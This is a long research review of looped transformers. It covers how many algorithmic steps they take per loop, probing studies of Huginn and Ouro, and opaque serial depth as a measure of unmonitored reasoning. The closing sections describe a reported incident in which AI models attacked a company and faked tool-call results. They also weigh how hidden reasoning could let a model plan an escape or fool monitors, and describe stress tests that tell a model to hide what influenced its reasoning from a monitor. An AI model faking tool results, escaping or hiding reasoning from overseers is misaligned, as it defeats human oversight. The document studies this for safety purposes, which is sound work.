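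In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained one network on insertion sort with step labels and another on only the inputs and final answers. On lists of 64 numbers, they read a provisional answer after every iteration and compared it with the network's final answer. The network trained without labels settled almost all of its answers in the first few iterations, while the one trained with labels kept some of the sequential order of insertion sort.

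Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also varied the number of iterations in their improved version of the network without labels. They normally set it in proportion to the length of the list, as for insertion sort. When they used the number that bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort would take, the score stayed between 89.7% and 91.1%, with differences far smaller than the variation between runs. Bubble sort's number grows with the square of the length, so most of its iterations can't have contributed much.

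The likely reason is that sorting, as CLRS sets it up, doesn't need a sequence of steps. The network has to point from each number to the one just before it in sorted order. If every node receives all the other numbers, it can keep the largest one below its own, and all nodes can do this in the same iteration. Insertion sort is a poor reference procedure for such a network, much as adding bits one at a time is a poor one for a looped transformer that can add them all at once.

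The network with step labels had one output for the labelled steps and another for the final answer. The steps came out roughly in order, but the network had difficulty relating them to its final answers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may treat the steps as a separate task. Reading a sequence of correct steps from a network's states is therefore weak evidence that its answer depends on them, at least when training rewarded the sequence itself.

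Removing the labels worked less well for depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. Engelmayer and colleagues describe depth-first search as inherently sequential when a fixed order decides which neighbour comes first. The improved network without labels scored 34.5% on it, and a standard network with labels scored 39.7%. The network without labels scored 99.95% on breadth-first search, which spreads out from the start in all directions at once. Step labels alone do not make depth-first search easy, although an earlier study reached a perfect score on it with another technique.

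### Regression and the choice of reference procedure

Researchers also study step counts for in-context regression. The prompt contains examples, each a list of numbers x with a label y. The label is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with the same weights in every example. The network has to predict the label of a new x. The exact solution requires inverting a matrix S computed from the examples. Two well-known methods approximate this solution step by step, and one needs far fewer steps than the other.

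When each example is a single number, S is a number s, and the network needs 1/s. Let m be the current estimate of 1/s and e = 1 − s·m its error.

- Gradient descent changes m to m + η(1 − s·m), where η is a fixed step size. The new error is (1 − η·s)·e, so every step shrinks the error by the same factor.
- Newton's method changes m to 2m − s·m². The new error is 1 − 2s·m + s²·m², which is e².

If s = 2, η = 0.25 and the first estimate is 0.25, the errors are:

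| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| Newton's method | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.000015 |

Four Newton steps reduce the error as much as 15 gradient steps. The same algebra holds for matrices. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed matrix, like following one more edge of a graph. Each step of Newton's method squares the error, like squaring the table of reachable nodes. A layer that performs one Newton step can therefore be described as taking either one step of Newton's method or many steps of gradient descent.

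In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an untied 12-layer transformer on examples with 20 numbers each. They retrained the output layer separately for each layer to get its prediction, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave the errors most similar to that layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton steps. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with the number of layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of those steps.

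They then made the problem harder by giving half of the directions in the data 100 times the variance of the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 steps, as it had on the easier data. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out k Newton steps in k + 8 layers, at one step per layer. The trained network was faster than this construction. Similar errors don't show that the network computes the same quantities as Newton's method, and another fast method fitted its layers about as well, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network learned some method of this fast kind.

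The best-known results on looped transformers suggest that they learn gradient descent. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reported that looped networks could match standard ones on regression with fewer parameters. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied a network that loops one simplified attention layer, without softmax, L times. They proved that the weights with the lowest loss perform L steps of gradient descent, one per loop, with a fixed matrix that rescales the gradient to suit the typical spread of the data.

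The theorem's assumptions largely determine this result, which seems to contradict Fu and colleagues directly. Gatmiry and colleagues fix the form of the weights in advance, so that each loop changes the labels but not the examples. In effect, each loop multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix once. Newton's method would need to store an improving estimate of the inverse, and the state has no place for it. The theorem therefore applies to the best version of gradient descent, not to the algorithm that an unrestricted looped transformer would learn.

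The theorem also requires very long prompts, about 655 million examples for two loops and 10 numbers per example. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, training converged to nearly the predicted weights with far fewer examples, even when the prompt had fewer examples than each example had numbers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, as expected if each loop is one more step of the same algorithm.

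Later work has improved the theory, but each loop still performs one step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that Gatmiry and colleagues' bound on the loss is worse than what a single gradient step can achieve, and proves a tighter bound under which two or more loops do beat one layer. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that the prompt can be shorter if the examples are well spread out. The error then falls at least as fast as exp(−T/2κ), where T is the number of loops and κ measures how unevenly the examples are spread. Under this bound, doubling κ doubles the number of loops needed, whereas the number of steps Newton's method needs grows only with the logarithm of κ.

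The most recent result is for a different task, finding the direction in which the data vary most. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix computed from the data and rescaling the result. If the matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, a vector that starts with equal parts of both has 16 times as much of the first after four steps. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that training a simplified looped transformer produces exactly this algorithm, with one step per loop. Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that keeps vectors at a similar scale, does the rescaling.

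Wu and colleagues describe this as a bias of training, because many algorithms could solve the task. A faster algorithm would square the matrix at each step, and after four steps the ratio would be 65,536 to 1. But each loop of their network adds a multiple of the matrix-vector product to the vector, and training increases that multiple until the product dominates. Such a loop multiplies the vector by the matrix only once and never squares the matrix. As with regression, the design seems to exclude the faster algorithm before training begins.

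### What the comparisons isolate

The studies differ from each other in many ways at once, so the most reliable conclusions come from what each one varied internally:

| Study | Same weights at every layer or iteration | Varied within the study |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | no | task, depth |
| Li and colleagues | no | earlier training, model family and size, order of the data |
| Engelmayer and colleagues | yes | algorithm behind the step labels, kind of processor |
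| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | yes | step labels, number of iterations |
| Fu and colleagues | no | spread of the data, width, depth |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | yes, with untied networks for comparison | weight tying, number of loops, number of examples |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | layer normalization |

Weight tying is the most important difference here, and only Gatmiry and colleagues vary it. They found that one layer looped L times reached about the same loss as L separate layers. This suggests that tying does not explain why their results differ from those of Fu and colleagues, and that the simplified attention is a more likely explanation. But they compared losses, and Zhang and colleagues' controls compared accuracies. Neither comparison shows which procedure an untied network follows.

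The contrast between Li and colleagues' scans and Zhang and colleagues' frontiers does not settle the matter either. Both groups used shuffles and scored every position, so neither the task nor the supervision explains the difference. But Li and colleagues' models had 12 layers for 100 shuffles, mostly started from a language model, and were trained on long sequences from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues' networks started from random weights and lists of four, and usually had enough loops for a frontier to advance slowly. A fairer test would train a two-layer block looped six times and an untied 12-layer network on the same lists of 100, and measure when each position settles.

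The effect of step labels is clearer, because Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared networks with and without them on the same task, sorting. Labels made the network more sequential, and without them it finished early. On S4, by contrast, looped transformers slowed down to fill the loops they had. Those transformers had no step labels either, so the difference probably comes from the task. Sorting, like parity, can be solved in about one round, and Zhang and colleagues' parity networks also left most of a generous budget unused.

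## What released looped language models show

General language models are harder to study than the small networks, because nobody knows which procedure they follow on a given question. Two looped language models, Huginn and Ouro, have public weights, and several groups have examined their internal states. The models' scores usually rise over the first few loops and then level off. There is little evidence that they use more loops for problems with more steps.

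### Two ways to loop a language model

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input once, a core of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. A run with 16 loops applies 68 layers in total, and one with 32 loops applies 132. The core starts from random numbers and receives the processed input again before every loop. During training, the number of loops varied and the loss was computed only on the final output.

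Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, so the smaller model's 24 layers unroll to 96 and the larger model's 48 unroll to 192. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops and reduced them to four when the loss became unstable, so the loop count reflects what they could train rather than an estimate of how many steps reasoning takes. They made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers partway through training. Training scores Ouro's prediction after every loop, so each loop has to end with a usable answer. A small added component, the exit gate, estimates after each loop whether to stop.

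### Tests with a known number of steps

Zhu and colleagues ran their controlled tests on small models trained from scratch, not on Ouro itself. In one test, the model must evaluate an arithmetic expression and give the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. For example, (7 × 8) + 5 is 61, so the answer is 15. All the networks in the table apply 12 layers in total, and each figure is the best of three runs.

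| Layers in block × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 (no looping) | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping helped on the longest expressions. Without it, a two-layer network reached 7.5% accuracy and a three-layer network 11.0%. But four loops did better than six, so more loops did not always improve accuracy. The number of operations is also a poor measure of how many sequential steps an expression needs, since a network can evaluate separate branches at the same time. An expression with 24 operations needs only five rounds if its branches are balanced, but 24 if each operation depends on the one before.

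The other test uses invented facts about 500 people, such as who is whose teacher or instructor, and every question requires the network to follow three of these relations in a row. A six-layer network learned to do this from fewer examples when it looped twice, and from fewer still when it looped four times. This shows that looping makes the skill easier to learn, but not how many relations the network follows per loop, because every question involves three.

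### Ouro's scores after each loop

Ouro can answer after any number of loops, including more than the four used in training. The models answer MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions without written reasoning. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro write out their reasoning before answering the competition problems in OlympiadBench and AIME.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
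|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

On MMLU, the second, third and fourth loops add 19.2, 6.3 and 0.7 points for the smaller model and 16.1, 5.9 and 1.0 points for the larger one. The gains are similar although each loop of the larger model has twice as many layers. Both models level off close to the number of loops they had in training, whereas the larger model should need fewer loops if the questions required a fixed amount of serial computation. This pattern resembles how Zhang and colleagues' networks adjusted their speed to the loops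 available, but it is weak evidence for the same effect, because the larger model was built from the smaller one and both were trained on the output of every loop.

The Thinking models run all their loops for every token. They score very low after one loop, perhaps because small errors add up over a long solution. More loops could help by making each written step more reliable, without adding any algorithm steps between tokens.

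Zhu and colleagues also compared subjects within MMLU. From one loop to four, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. They conclude that looping helps reasoning more than recall. The pattern holds only loosely, however, because the subjects that seem to need the most steps did not gain the most. High-school psychology rose from 42% to 84%, while college mathematics rose from 29% to 44% and abstract algebra from 27% to 36%.

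The exit gate lets the number of loops vary with the input. Zhu and colleagues trained it to continue when another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error. That reduction may have little to do with how many algorithm steps remain. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% on MMLU, compared with 67% when it used four loops on every question.

Later loops can also change answers. Ouro was asked whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs mean the same thing. Its answers after loops 2 and 4 matched for only 36% of the pairs, and they hardly changed after loop 4. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that the loops do real computation. But the answers would match about half the time by chance if "yes" and "no" were equally likely, so the low agreement may partly reflect a general shift towards one answer.

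### What probes found inside

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave it problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran 16 loops. It got 19% right. They then kept 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn did one operation per loop, 6 should become a likely output before 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results became likely together in the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. Around loop 6, the two swapped order in most examples. This might mean that the model was checking its answer, but they did not investigate this.

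This is evidence against a slow calculation whose results appear one at a time, but it doesn't rule out two operations within one loop, which a four-layer core could manage, or recall of a familiar sum. Lu and colleagues read only the last position of the input, so they could have missed intermediate values at earlier positions, where some of Liang and colleagues' networks kept them. The results also depend on the decoder. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words like "friendships", but the same state gave digits when Lu and colleagues passed it through Huginn's two output layers before decoding it. They do not rule out reasoning that their tools can't detect.

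Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops to test whether their states settle, measuring how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. Huginn and two of the others settled quickly into a repeating cycle, in which each layer returns to its own fixed state every loop. The smaller Ouro model kept drifting. Within each loop, Ouro's layers went through much the same stages as those of a whole ordinary model, from mixing information across tokens to refining the next-token prediction. Each of its loops is therefore closer to a full pass of a language model than to one operation of an algorithm.

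Settling doesn't show whether a model finished a long calculation, since one that never began it would also settle. Whether a model settles also depends on its design. In a separate experiment, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number controls how much of the old state passes directly into the next loop. At 0.25, the models stayed about as accurate when run for many more loops than in training, but at 1, their predictions got worse beyond the training range.

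The most detailed probe is the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied to Huginn and the larger Ouro model. For a given layer, it estimates how small changes in the state affect a later state, averaged over 1,000 texts. This average gives a linear map that carries the state forward to a point where the output layer can decode it. The lens can pick up concepts that never appear in the prompt:

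- When Ouro completed "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the city of", Paris was the top reading at the end of loop 1.
- For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", loop 1 gave words like "boots" and "footwear". Italy appeared in loop 2.
- For 47 + 38, the end of loop 2 showed "eighty", but the answer settled only in loop 4.

Wang and Reid conclude that harder tasks take more loops, but their few hand-picked examples don't show that tasks with more steps take more loops. The first two questions both go from a clue to a country and then to a fact about it, yet Paris, the final answer to the first, appeared earlier than Italy, the intermediate answer to the second. The model may also have skipped the country in the first question, since the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On ordinary text, Ouro's top prediction after loop 3 matched its final one for 92% of tokens,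 but the exit gate still put almost half of its probability on loop 4.

Huginn keeps recomputing some answers after they become readable. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo was readable by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable through loop 16. Huginn receives its input again at every loop, and when Wang and Reid removed that input from loop 8 onward, the answers to their test prompts became unreadable within one or two loops. When they replaced it with the input of a different prompt, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the switch at loop 12. The new answer ranked near the top within about four loops. Huginn's sixteen loops therefore do not amount to sixteen successive steps. Ouro also rebuilds ideas such as "Italy" in the next loop instead of passing them on in the same form.

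### What another loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a price on looping. They trained 116 models, all with 20 unrolled layers, of which 16 came from a block that ran once, twice, four or eight times. A model with more loops had a smaller block, so the amount of computation per token stayed about the same. They then fitted the prediction error on held-out web text to an effective number of parameters:

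N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so a block looped four times is worth about 1.9 times its own parameters, and one looped eight times about 2.6 times. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops did about as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion.

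The value of a loop also depends on how the model is trained. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent the training signal back through only the last few loops, as Huginn's developers did, φ fell to 0.38. Adding parallel paths that carry information between loops raised it to 0.65. These results are for predicting web text, where much of the error is unrelated to long reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models lagged on such text but caught up or did better on reasoning tests.

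Larger models can get worse with more loops. For *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from scratch. The versions with one, two, three and four loops scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The paper's advice to "only loop once" means one extra pass, or two loops in total.

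This result doesn't carry over directly to Huginn or Ouro, because LoopCoder-v2 loops in an unusual way. To run loops in parallel, each position starts a new loop with the previous position's state instead of its own. In later loops, attention reads fresh states only from nearby positions and reads distant positions mainly through states saved from the first loop. That would make it hard to pass intermediate results over long distances from one loop to the next. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline after two loops to the shift in position, which they say does a roughly constant amount of harm at every loop while the benefit of looping again shrinks. But they measure the harm as a distance between states and the benefit as a change in predictions, so the two can't be compared directly. Their analysis makes the decline after two loops plausible but doesn't show that it had to start there.

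### Several explanations for a flat curve

In Lu and colleagues' tests, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, was 3.1% with 4 loops and no written steps. It was 4.9% with 32 loops and 4.6% with 256. With written steps, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring. The leveling off without written steps has at least three possible explanations.

If accuracy levels off after a few loops, the model may have finished early because the problem was short or because it remembered the answer, as Ouro perhaps did with Paris. It may have computed many steps in the first loops, which Ouro's training encourages by scoring the answer after each loop. Or the later loops may only preserve an answer without advancing the reasoning, as in Huginn. In that case, accuracy can level off far below 100% because the model never solves the harder problems. Huginn's very low scores on GSM8K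 fit this last explanation best and make it unlikely that it finished most of the problems early.

A better test would use chains of different lengths and find the loop at which each answer settles, as Zhang and colleagues did with small networks. If the later loops do no reasoning, accuracy falls on longer chains and extra loops don't restore it. The test would be hard to run on Ouro because it was trained with only four loops. A model that computes four steps per loop and one that doubles the number of completed steps with each loop would both finish 16 steps at loop 4. Each of Ouro's loops also has 48 layers, so it may cover much more than four steps.

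### Whether these models double their reach

None of these studies gives direct evidence that Huginn or Ouro doubles the distance it covers with each loop. Zhu and colleagues' reachability theorem applies to a constructed network. Early settling is consistent with doubling, but also with the other explanations. The probes mostly used two-step questions, where doubling and going one step at a time are the same computation. The two procedures take different numbers of rounds only when there are at least four elements to combine.

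The measurements from small networks are also difficult to repeat on these models. Calculating Zhang and colleagues' τ, the loop at which an answer settles, requires a known correct value at each position, which a word problem doesn't provide. Even for simple sums, the procedure to compare the model against is unknown. Adding 47 and 38 by the school method gives 15 for the last digits and then 85, but Ouro's "eighty" is not the result of either step. It may be an estimate, or just the first word of the answer. A number may also be split into several tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, and its value need not be stored at any one of them. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only single-digit results, which partly explains why only 67 of their 2,000 problems remained.

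## What a loop count says about reasoning depth

Loop counts became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about later models with far more loops. The dispute is about how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and a loop count is only partial evidence of that.

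### Why unwritten work matters

An ordinary transformer has to write out long serial reasoning because each pass starts again at the first layer. Later passes can use what earlier ones computed, but each layer receives only results from the layers below it, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token.

Sheffield and colleagues would want to read this text to catch behaviour such as a model starting an unauthorized copy of itself, or performing well in training to gain power later. A model can consider many plans in parallel, but they argue that it has to develop and revise a specific plan in sequence. They accept that a model could do some harmful things without much sequential reasoning. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what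 happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Counting opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model does between the prompt and the answer as one circuit, and mark the points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers or applies a function to one. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a wide layer is slightly deeper than a narrow one.

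Finding the shallowest circuit of reasonable size is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write down a circuit that follows the network's own operations and count its depth. The true depth can't be higher than this, but it may be much lower. They did this for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Upper limit on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
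|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length increases the largest model's depth by just 20.

Sheffield and colleagues, who work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own version on its blog in September 2026. The main change is a stricter rule for which points count as readable. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text or code. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as its internal states. They also allow more powerful gates, which can compute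 any function of two 32-bit values, and they limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, this gives roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of length 1,152 and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954, made up of 22 layers of depth 73, which attend only to nearby tokens, 4 layers of depth 79, which attend to the whole text, and 32 for the output.

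This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. The two figures use different gates and are both upper limits, so they don't contradict each other, but they can't be compared directly. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their architecture secret should report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted in the same way.

The formula also shows why ordinary models have deepened slowly. Doubling the length of the vectors adds 4 to the depth of each layer, about 5% for Gemma 3 1B, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth among open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If this trend continues, depth would double every three to four years.

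### How loops add depth

Looping multiplies the depth of the repeated block. If Gemma 3 1B ran its 26 layers four times before each token, its depth would rise from 1,954 to 7,720. The layers outside the block count only once, so Huginn's depth slightly less than doubles when it goes from 16 to 32 loops.

Running a model twice instead of once adds as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written just after the first reports, argues that 32 layers looped twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and perhaps slightly easier, because reusing the same weights limits what the network can compute.

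Other designs add far more depth. In continuous thought, 1,000 steps would give 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can store its internal states and reuse them in later conversations, the size of the model and the length of the text alone don't limit its depth.

Multiplying the block's depth by the number of loops also assumes that each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, as is normal. Huginn's developers also proposed a design that saves memory by letting different loops share this storage, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that its depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. The first loop at a new token could read what a later loop stored at the previous token and continue from there. If each token extended the chain by five loops, 1,000 tokens would give a chain of 5,000 loops, even if no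 token used more than ten. In such a model, limiting the loops per token wouldn't keep the amount of unwritten reasoning small.

### Loops, depth and steps on 1,000 edges

In a looped model, the number of loops, the serial depth of the computation and the number of steps in a person's account of the solution can all be different. Suppose 1,001 nodes stand in a row, joined by 1,000 edges, and a network has to decide whether there is a path from one end to the other. A person would describe the solution as following 1,000 edges. The table shows four ways a network could solve it:

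| Procedure | Layers in block | Loops | Layers run in total | Entries kept at each node, besides its edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge per loop | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Four edges per loop | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Doubling the reach | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,001 |
| Tripling the reach | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1,001 |

In the first two rows, each node only records whether the search has reached it, and every layer extends the search by one edge. The network with 250 loops does the same computation as the one with 1,000, but in larger blocks. The last two rows have much less serial depth. Ten doublings reach 1,024 edges and seven triplings reach 2,187, while nine doublings or six triplings would fall short. Tripling also needs undirected edges.

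This method needs more width because every node must hold a list with an entry for every other node, which makes about a million entries instead of about a thousand. If the nodes form a simple row, a single pointer at each node would be enough, but a branching graph needs something like the lists.

The block's depth times the number of loops gives an upper limit on the serial depth, but the limit can be very loose. Combining information from 1,001 nodes takes one multiplication and ten rounds of addition, or 11 gates in sequence. Ignoring everything else in the layer, a network that follows one edge per loop for 1,000 loops has a depth of 11,000, and one that uses ten loops of doubling has a depth of 110. Both networks give the same answer on every graph with 1,001 nodes. Opaque serial depth is a property of the function rather than the network that computes it, so the network with 1,000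 loops also has an opaque serial depth of at most about 110. The doubling circuit needs about 20 billion gates, far fewer than the 10²⁶ that Sheffield and colleagues allow.

This result is strange for monitoring, because a network that follows 1,000 edges in sequence has done many steps of work without writing them down, even if a shorter method exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar problem with lookup tables. In principle, a huge but shallow table could reproduce everything a deep network does, yet the network might still be doing sophisticated reasoning. Their limit on circuit size rules out such tables, but they suspect that other cases remain. For practical decisions, they suggest it may be prudent to consider only circuits that experts judge natural.

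Suppose a network runs 32 loops but its answer settles at loop 8. If this happens on every input, the first eight loops compute the same function as all 32, so the serial depth is at most a quarter of what the loop count suggests. The number of algorithm steps could still be far below or far above 32. By loop 8, the network could have followed 8 edges at one per loop, 32 at four per loop, or 256 by doubling the distance each loop. The question may also have needed only two steps, or the network may have remembered the answer.

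### Depth as a proxy for hidden reasoning

The strongest argument for measuring depth is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the architecture, the training method and the way the model will run. Sheffield and colleagues consider this the measure's main practical advantage, because developers can use depth when deciding which models to train. On inherently serial problems, depth also limits how much a network can compute before it has to output something, no matter how training went.

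They also describe several weaknesses:

- Their measure counts written reasoning as readable even if it becomes garbled during training. They accept this because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay clear.
- Training a model to fold several written steps into one pass leaves the depth unchanged. The same is true of a looped network that learns to cover four positions per loop instead of one.
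- Cheap operations can dominate the count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normalizes small tables of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, and each normalization adds 100 to the depth. This comes to 12,200, although the operation uses no learned weights and clearly can't do any planning.
- The measure doesn't distinguish between one deep model working alone and many such models exchanging internal states with each other, which they consider more dangerous.

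Two looped models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much of a long problem they solve without writing out intermediate steps.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that what a model can do without written reasoning is closer to what people care about, but they object that there is no standard way to test it. A model may not use its full ability when told to answer immediately, or may deliberately do badly. Heavy fine-tuning, on the other hand, may teach it new abilities. Test results are also available only after training.

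Critics of depth limits argue that a shallow model can do a great deal in parallel. In the forum post, Geoffrey Irving reports that the circuit complexity experts he has asked so far think a limit is useful only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". In the row of nodes, twenty doublings cover more than a million edges, so a few hundred layers are more than enough for almost any chain that has a shortcut. When a real network can't cover such a chain, the cause is that it is too narrow or didn't learn the shortcut in training, and depth measures neither.

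Fabien Roger, also cited in the post, set a far higher threshold. He proposed that an AI still reasons mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable points. He put one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so it could loop 250 times without exceeding the threshold. Sheffield and colleagues count 1,954 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, so the threshold means little unless everyone counts the same way.

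The post describes a comparison of open-weight models that measured how long a task, in human working time, each model could do without written reasoning. This length doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. But according to the post, several other differences between the models could have affected the result, and loops probably add less than separate layers do. The estimate still suggests that a twofold change in depth could matter.

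### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X to the reports. His post is the primary source for the claim that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the post at length.

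The statement doesn't give Astra's loop count, and 120 layers could be two loops of 60, ten of 12 or forty of 3. The forum post guesses three or four loops, reasoning that one pass of a looped model is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Pachocki did not explain how OpenAI measures depth. The statement would mean much less if OpenAI counted depth separately for each token and Astra's loops shared their stored states, but nothing in the public statements suggests that they do.

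Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by about 22% a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, objected that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra could run much deeper and perform better, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. According to the forum post, this possibility is the main difference between looped and ordinary models of the same depth. A developer would have to train a new model to make an ordinary one deeper, but could train a looped one with few loops, which takes less compute, and raise the number afterwards.

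Evidence from public models is mixed on whether adding loops helps. Some of Kohli and colleagues' small networks solved longer chains with extra loops, but Ouro's scores fell, and training LoopCoder-v2 with more than two loops made it worse. The incentive to add loops is also unclear, because findings conflict on whether looping saves compute. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less compute, but in Schwethelm and colleagues' tests on web text, a looped model needed more compute than an ordinary one that did equally well.

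It also isn't clear how much hidden reasoning would be dangerous. The forum post's author lowered their estimate of the threshold after the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models faked the results of tool calls. A model might not need to work out a whole escape plan in one pass, only a way to fake tool calls, which would give it more time to think unmonitored. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for this but thinks ten or twenty times might be.

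### Monitoring Ouro with more loops

OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) discuss two possible reasons in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. Astra may write less because it is more capable, or because extra computation per token reduces its need to write. They tested the second explanation on the Thinking versions of Ouro.

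In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presents the correct answer as the user's guess. Another language model, the monitor, reads Ouro's written reasoning and judges whether Ouro reports relying on the guess. In the other three tasks, the prompt adds a condition that Ouro should take into account. The stress-test prompts add an instruction to hide the influence of the guess or condition, and one version also includes a warning about the monitor.

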